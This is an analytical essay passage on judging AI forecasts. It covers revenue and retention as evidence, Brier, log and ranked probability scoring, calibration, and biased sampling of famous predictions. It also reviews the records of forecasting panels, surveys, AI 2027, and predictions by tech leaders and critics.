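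Switching between models is useful evidence because it shows what buyers do after comparing them. A forecaster could measure the share of a group of buyers' existing work that moves to a new model within, say, 90 days of its release. This data would be convenient to collect on OpenRouter, where users can change models without signing a new contract. But those users are also unusually willing to switch, so the result would overstate how quickly a large company would switch.

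Fable 5's suspension created a natural experiment of this kind. Some customers must have moved work to other models between 12 June and 1 July. If most of them returned once Fable 5 was available again, even though the substitutes were cheaper, that would be strong evidence that they found it more useful. If they stayed away, either the substitutes were good enough or the customers no longer trusted Fable 5 to stay available.

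Repeat use helps distinguish customers who find a product valuable from those who are only curious. The nearest published measure is Anthropic's net revenue retention, which was about 900% in September 2026. For every $100 that customers had spent a year earlier, those same customers were now spending about $900. Anthropic's total revenue had grown roughly thirteenfold over twelve months. If both figures cover the same customers and periods, about 70% of the new total came from customers who had already used the product for a year.

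This is the best evidence in the accounts for Musk's view, because long-standing customers know what they are buying. But it doesn't show that Anthropic's models are better than anyone else's. Customers may have found more uses for AI in general and spent more with several suppliers at once. The same figure for OpenAI and Zhipu, calculated the same way, would allow a comparison.

### Predictions that revenue can settle

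A prediction about revenue, such as that Zhipu will take in 5 billion yuan in 2026, can be checked against the company's annual accounts. A prediction about a run rate is harder to check because the company chooses the formula and the month, so the resolution criterion should define the run rate and specify who has to publish the figure. Accounts can also settle some claims about adoption, such as how many customers will spend over $1 million a year with a company. Anthropic had more than 1,900 such customers in September, nearly twice as many as in April.

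Revenue can't show when a Chinese model will match Fable 5 in ability or usefulness. Kimi K3.1 Pro could be as useful as Fable 5 today and still earn Moonshot a small fraction of Anthropic's revenue next year, because the model is cheaper, other companies can run it, and Moonshot has fewer chips than Anthropic. Moonshot could also double its revenue by renting more computers without improving the model.

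High revenue is better evidence of a good model than low revenue is of a poor one. When experienced customers keep paying a high price although cheaper models score nearly as well, they probably get something extra for it. But a company that earns little may have a poor model, or it may be unable or unwilling to charge much for a good one. Anthropic's revenue therefore reasonably supports Musk's praise of the company, while Zhipu's low revenue only weakly supports his doubts about Chinese models.

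## Scoring forecasters over many predictions

If a Chinese model passed every test by 31 December, that would be little evidence that Tang forecasts well. A careful analyst could have made the same prediction, and so could someone who always predicts fast progress. Suppose good forecasters are right on 80% of such questions and careless ones on 50%, and a person is equally likely to be either. One correct prediction raises the chance that they are a good forecaster from 50% to 62%, while one wrong prediction lowers it to 29%. Getting 16 out of 20 predictions right would raise it to 98%.

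### How the scores work

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. The skill score compares a forecaster with a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

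A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative number is worse.

In an invented example, Ana gives an event a 0.8 probability of happening by 31 December 2026, Ben gives it 0.3, and the baseline is 0.45.

| | Ana (0.8) | Ben (0.3) | Baseline (0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event fails to happen | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.2025 |
| Brier score if it happens | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.3025 |
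| Log score if it fails to happen | 1.61 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Log score if it happens | 0.22 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Skill (Brier) if it fails to happen | −2.16 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Skill (Brier) if it happens | 0.87 | −0.62 | 0 |

Either Ana or Ben will beat the baseline on this question, whatever happens. But if the true chance was 45%, Ana's average Brier score over many such questions would be 0.37, Ben's would be 0.27 and the baseline's would be just under 0.25, so the baseline would have the best average despite never having the best score on any one question. Because skill on one question varies so much, a checker should average the scores over the whole list before dividing to calculate skill.

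The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If Tang's unhedged reply counts as 93% and he turns out to be wrong, his Brier score is 0.86 and his log score is 2.66. If it counts as 100%, his Brier score is 1 and his log score is infinite, so his average log score would stay infinite however well he did later. A checker who uses log scores on casual remarks should cap the probabilities assigned to them at, say, 99%. Metaculus ranks AI models by a score based on logarithms.

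Both scores are *proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. If someone believes an event has probability q and states p, their expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the squared term is zero only when p equals q, so reporting more or less confidence than you have makes the expected score worse. Some sensible-looking rules don't penalize misreporting in this way. If the penalty were the plain difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believed 70% would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%. Counting hits and misses has a similar fault, because it treats 51% and 99% as the same "yes".

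Even a proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if forecasters care about their average score. In a contest with hundreds of entrants and one prize, an extreme forecast has a better chance of coming first than an honest one.

To check a person's calibration, a scorer collects all the events to which that person gave about 80% and counts how many happened. A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. If five of ten events happen, someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who says 80% for five of the events, of which four happen, and 20% for the other five, of which one happens, is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score of 0.16, because they could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

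Small samples rarely prove that anyone is badly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten predictions at 80% will get six or fewer right about 12% of the time. The chance of getting 30 or fewer right out of 50 is about 0.1%. These calculations assume that the outcomes are independent, but the outcomes of AI predictions often aren't. One unusually fast year can make a dozen optimistic forecasts come true together.

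When many forecasters are tested, some will look skilled by luck. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, analysed ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasting systems that had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026. The benchmark gives forecasters the current market price on some questions, and 442 of them did worse than that price. If all 527 had merely matched the price, about 26 would still have passed a test that forecasters pass by luck one time in twenty. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found that none had beaten the price.

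Raw scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable either. In *How well can large language models predict the future*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench, slightly worse than the score for superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests. Rethink Priorities calculated a score of 0.21 for the AI researchers who answered a 2016 survey on future milestones, but the researchers may have faced harder questions. Grading also affects scores. The researchers' score was 0.19 before the reviewer changed the verdicts on two milestones.

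### Forecasts given as dates

A date forecast can be turned into a series of yes-or-no forecasts. The checker fixes several deadlines in advance, asks what probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by each, and averages the Brier scores. (Statisticians call this the ranked probability score.)

Suppose the deadlines are the ends of 2026, 2027 and 2028, and the event happens in mid-2027. A forecaster who gave 10%, 40% and 70% scores 0.01, 0.36 and 0.09, an average of 0.15. Someone who just said "2026" implied 100% at all three deadlines and averages 0.33. Someone who said "2028" also averages 0.33, and someone who said "2030" averages 0.67. The method therefore penalises early and late predictions equally and rewards admitting uncertainty.

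Forecasting the same event by several dates lets scoring start before the event happens. In late 2025 a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion. The median expert gave a 5% chance of this happening by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. At the first deadline, that forecast will get a Brier score of 0.0025 if the event hasn't happened and 0.90 if it has.

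When a forecaster predicts a quantity, the checker can note where the result fell in the forecaster's range. Over many questions, about half the results should fall below the forecaster's median and about a fifth below their 20th percentile.

### What panels of forecasters got wrong

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes an early test of AI forecasters. In a contest that began in August 2021, forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for 30 June of each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected the best score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% in the first year. It rose to 50.3%, far outside the range they had thought likely. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. But progress was slower than they predicted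 on recognising images altered to fool the model.

The MATH result of 50.3% came out on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too high. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter, but that can't fully explain the miss, because Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

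Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for 2023. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU. He ranked himself level with the Metaculus crowd, ahead of the AI experts and superforecasters from another tournament, and ranked Hypermind last. He acknowledged that two questions are too few to rank forecasters reliably.

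A larger survey asked 421 people, mostly recruited through the AI Digest website's posts and newsletter, to forecast AI progress through the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks. The group overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. It badly underestimated scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, partly because many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on it. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

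The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

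The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is the most systematic of these efforts. Every month it surveys AI scientists, industry professionals, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In the survey of November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The experts were clearly too cautious, but a reader pointed out that 33% meant only 5 of 15 problems. The earlier leading models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them.

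The panel was too cautious again in spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey asked for the longest task, in hours of human work, that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. More than 80% of the rise that experts expected by December had happened in under three weeks. Anthropic had announced the model before the survey opened, so the panel could have allowed for a forthcoming result.

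### A scenario, a yearly list and one person's record

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might advance to superintelligence. One of its authors, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, and that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The scenario attaches no probabilities to its predictions, so nobody can give it a Brier score.

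*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) put progress on the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure is an average across several categories. The mean of the 15 individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 are about computing power. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of in June, as the scenario had predicted.

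In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* raised the project's estimate to between 70 and 90%, with a working figure of about 75%. Some of the rise may have come from a change in what was counted, because the update dropped the predictions about benchmark scores in mid-2025, which included one of the worst misses, and those about computing power in late 2025. The largest remaining error was in how much the public would care about AI, and the authors now wonder whether they chose the wrong survey to measure it. Their current forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they can't be marked wrong if governments or companies deliberately slow it down.

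The State of AI Report (2026) deserves credit for grading its own predictions in public. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next year, and their wording never changes afterward. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The report argues correctly that a coin flip is the wrong baseline, since most of the predicted events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, were unlikely to begin with. But it gives no probabilities, so the record can't show whether the forecasters knew which of their predictions were safe.

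Many of these forecasters' failed predictions came true later. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. The prediction counted as a miss in 2019, three years before chips became central to American export controls.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the best model's 50% time horizon on software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Weeks later METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. Because measurements in this range are so uncertain,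 her forecast may never get a precise score, even if everyone agrees that it was too low.

These records contain errors in both directions:

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind: MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| AI Digest survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
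| AI Digest survey: Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| AI Digest survey: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| AI Digest survey: combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| AI Digest survey: Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts: LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |

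Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them, and by larger margins. But no single correction would fix all these forecasts. The forecasts for MATH were too low, but raising every forecast in response would have worsened those for SWE-bench Verified, which were already too high.

### Four famous predictions about 2025

In 2024 Musk wrote, "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." The review *2025 in AI predictions* judges this mostly false, but notes that the comparison is difficult because AI is far better at some tasks than at others. "Any single human" includes the best person at each task, so a few superhuman abilities wouldn't make the prediction true. If "probably" is taken to mean 75%, his Brier score is 0.56. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists a separate prediction from Musk, which gives the end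 of 2026 as the date for artificial general intelligence.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. People often quote this without the "may", but that word makes the remark uncheckable. Even a firm version would be hard to judge, because programmers did use agents for real work in 2025, but the studies of output described earlier don't establish a material change across companies by that December.

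The same month, Mark Zuckerberg told Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would "probably" have an AI in 2025 that could work as a sort of mid-level engineer. At the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured, about five hours. Employers expect mid-level engineers to finish jobs that take days, and to succeed more than half the time. On that strict reading, his prediction was wrong and again scores 0.56. If he meant only that an AI could write code as well as a mid-level engineer when someone else defines the task, the verdict is "cannot decide".

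The sceptic Gary Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the Marcus-Brundage tasks by the end of that year. These are ten demanding tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Nobody seems to have shown one system doing five of them by then, so he was probably right. If his unhedged "will" counts as a 93% probability, his Brier score is 0.005 (lower is better). But a baseline that gave the same outcome 95% would have scored 0.0025, so he may have shown no skill. A prediction that something difficult won't happen within months is usually more likely to be right than a prediction that it will.

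### Why famous predictions are a biased sample

These four are famous for being bold or wrong, so they can't show whether company leaders forecast worse than sceptics. Suppose someone makes 100 predictions at 80%, and 80 come true. If journalists later mention half the misses and one in twenty of the hits, readers will see ten misses and four hits, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster will seem to be right 29% of the time. Fans can make a forecaster look too accurate by sharing only the hits.

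The people quoted are also unusual, because a list of headlines mostly samples prominent AI leaders. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compares the leaders "with the loudest microphones" to a panel of experts who expected much slower progress.

Short-term predictions can be scored first, so someone who is good at six-month forecasts and poor at five-year ones will look better at first than they deserve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions settled so far skew towards the shortest horizons. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that only 69 of 111 questions in a set of AI forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 had clear answers by June 2023.

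To draw a fair sample, a checker should choose the people, the period and the places to search before looking at any outcomes. For example, the sample could include every dated prediction about AI that the heads of ten companies and ten prominent critics made in 2025, in interviews, blog posts and posts on X. The checker then records every statement that fits, including dull ones, and counts repeats of the same claim once. If there are too many to check, the checker keeps a random selection. The person who restates the claims shouldn't know how they turned out. The checker should also report the share of predictions that can't be checked, because otherwise a forecaster who says "may" nine times out of ten can get an excellent record from the few predictions that remain.

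Software could help write and resolve forecasting questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that did both for 1,499 questions. A human expert checked 100 of its verdicts and found four errors. Only 29% of the events happened, so someone who always said "no" would have been right on 71% of the questions. A high hit rate may therefore only mean that a forecaster kept predicting no change.

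### Incentives and inside information

The Economist, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspects that some of the grandest claims about AI have "at least one eye on marketing". A founder raising money gains from predicting rapid success, and by the time the prediction fails, the company already has the money. A listed company's share price can respond to a prediction within hours. Critics have incentives too, since someone known for doubting AI may lose attention by agreeing with the companies.

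Forecasts can also support a request to government. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argued that the US may be able to secure a 12-to-24-month lead over China if it tightens export controls and stops distillation, and that Chinese companies could otherwise catch up or overtake it. Such controls would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic suspects Chinese officials of calling the controls futile in order to influence American policy. Neither side's interest shows that its forecast is wrong. But Anthropic's forecast is conditional and uses the word "may", so almost no outcome could show it to be wrong.

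The same people often know things that outsiders don't. A company head may have seen the next model's test results months before its release. One participant in the forecasting contests described in *AI forecasting two years in* skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score long before the public did. He could have beaten every outsider on that question without any skill at forecasting.

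Insiders have information that can make their forecasts more accurate, but also incentives that can bias them. A long record can help show which matters more for a particular person. If inside information matters more, they should beat the baseline on their own company's products over the next few months, but do no better than other forecasters on rivals' products or distant dates. If incentives matter more, their errors should favor outcomes that benefit them financially. This bias can be measured as the average probability they gave minus the share of events that happened. A founder whose forecasts average 85%, when only half the events happen, is 35 points too optimistic. Amodei's forecast about code predicted too early a date even though he could observe the subject from inside his company, but one case can't establish a pattern.

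Companies sometimes control both the forecast and the outcome. OpenAI decides its own risk ratings, and it removed the category that one of the AI Digest questions depended on. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Whoever judges whether the predictions came true should also be independent of those organisations.

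### What public bets add

A bet makes exaggeration expensive, and the odds a bettor accepts reveal something about their beliefs. Someone who risks $200 to win $100 expects to profit only if they think their chance of winning is above 200/300, or 67%. The two sides also have to agree on a deadline, a criterion and a judge, which most public predictions lack.

The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025. He defined it as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs) as competently as he does. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the forecast false. The offer shows that he was probably sincere, but not that he was well informed. Even the evidence of sincerity is weaker than the size of the bet suggests, because the publicity may have been worth part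 of the stake to him as a founder.

Bets reveal less about what very rich people believe, because $100,000 means little to them. A bet at even odds shows only that each side puts its chance of winning above 50%, so it can't distinguish someone who believes 55% from someone who believes 95%. A checker learns more from a series of bets at different odds, or from a probability stated with each bet.

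Betting also attracts people with inside information. One commenter on *AI forecasting two years in* wanted to encourage them, because their bets make the market's forecast more accurate. Another replied that employees and early testers who bet on secret results betray the company that trusted them. Such bets can make the market price a better baseline for scoring forecasters, but they also make it harder to judge a person's skill from their winnings.
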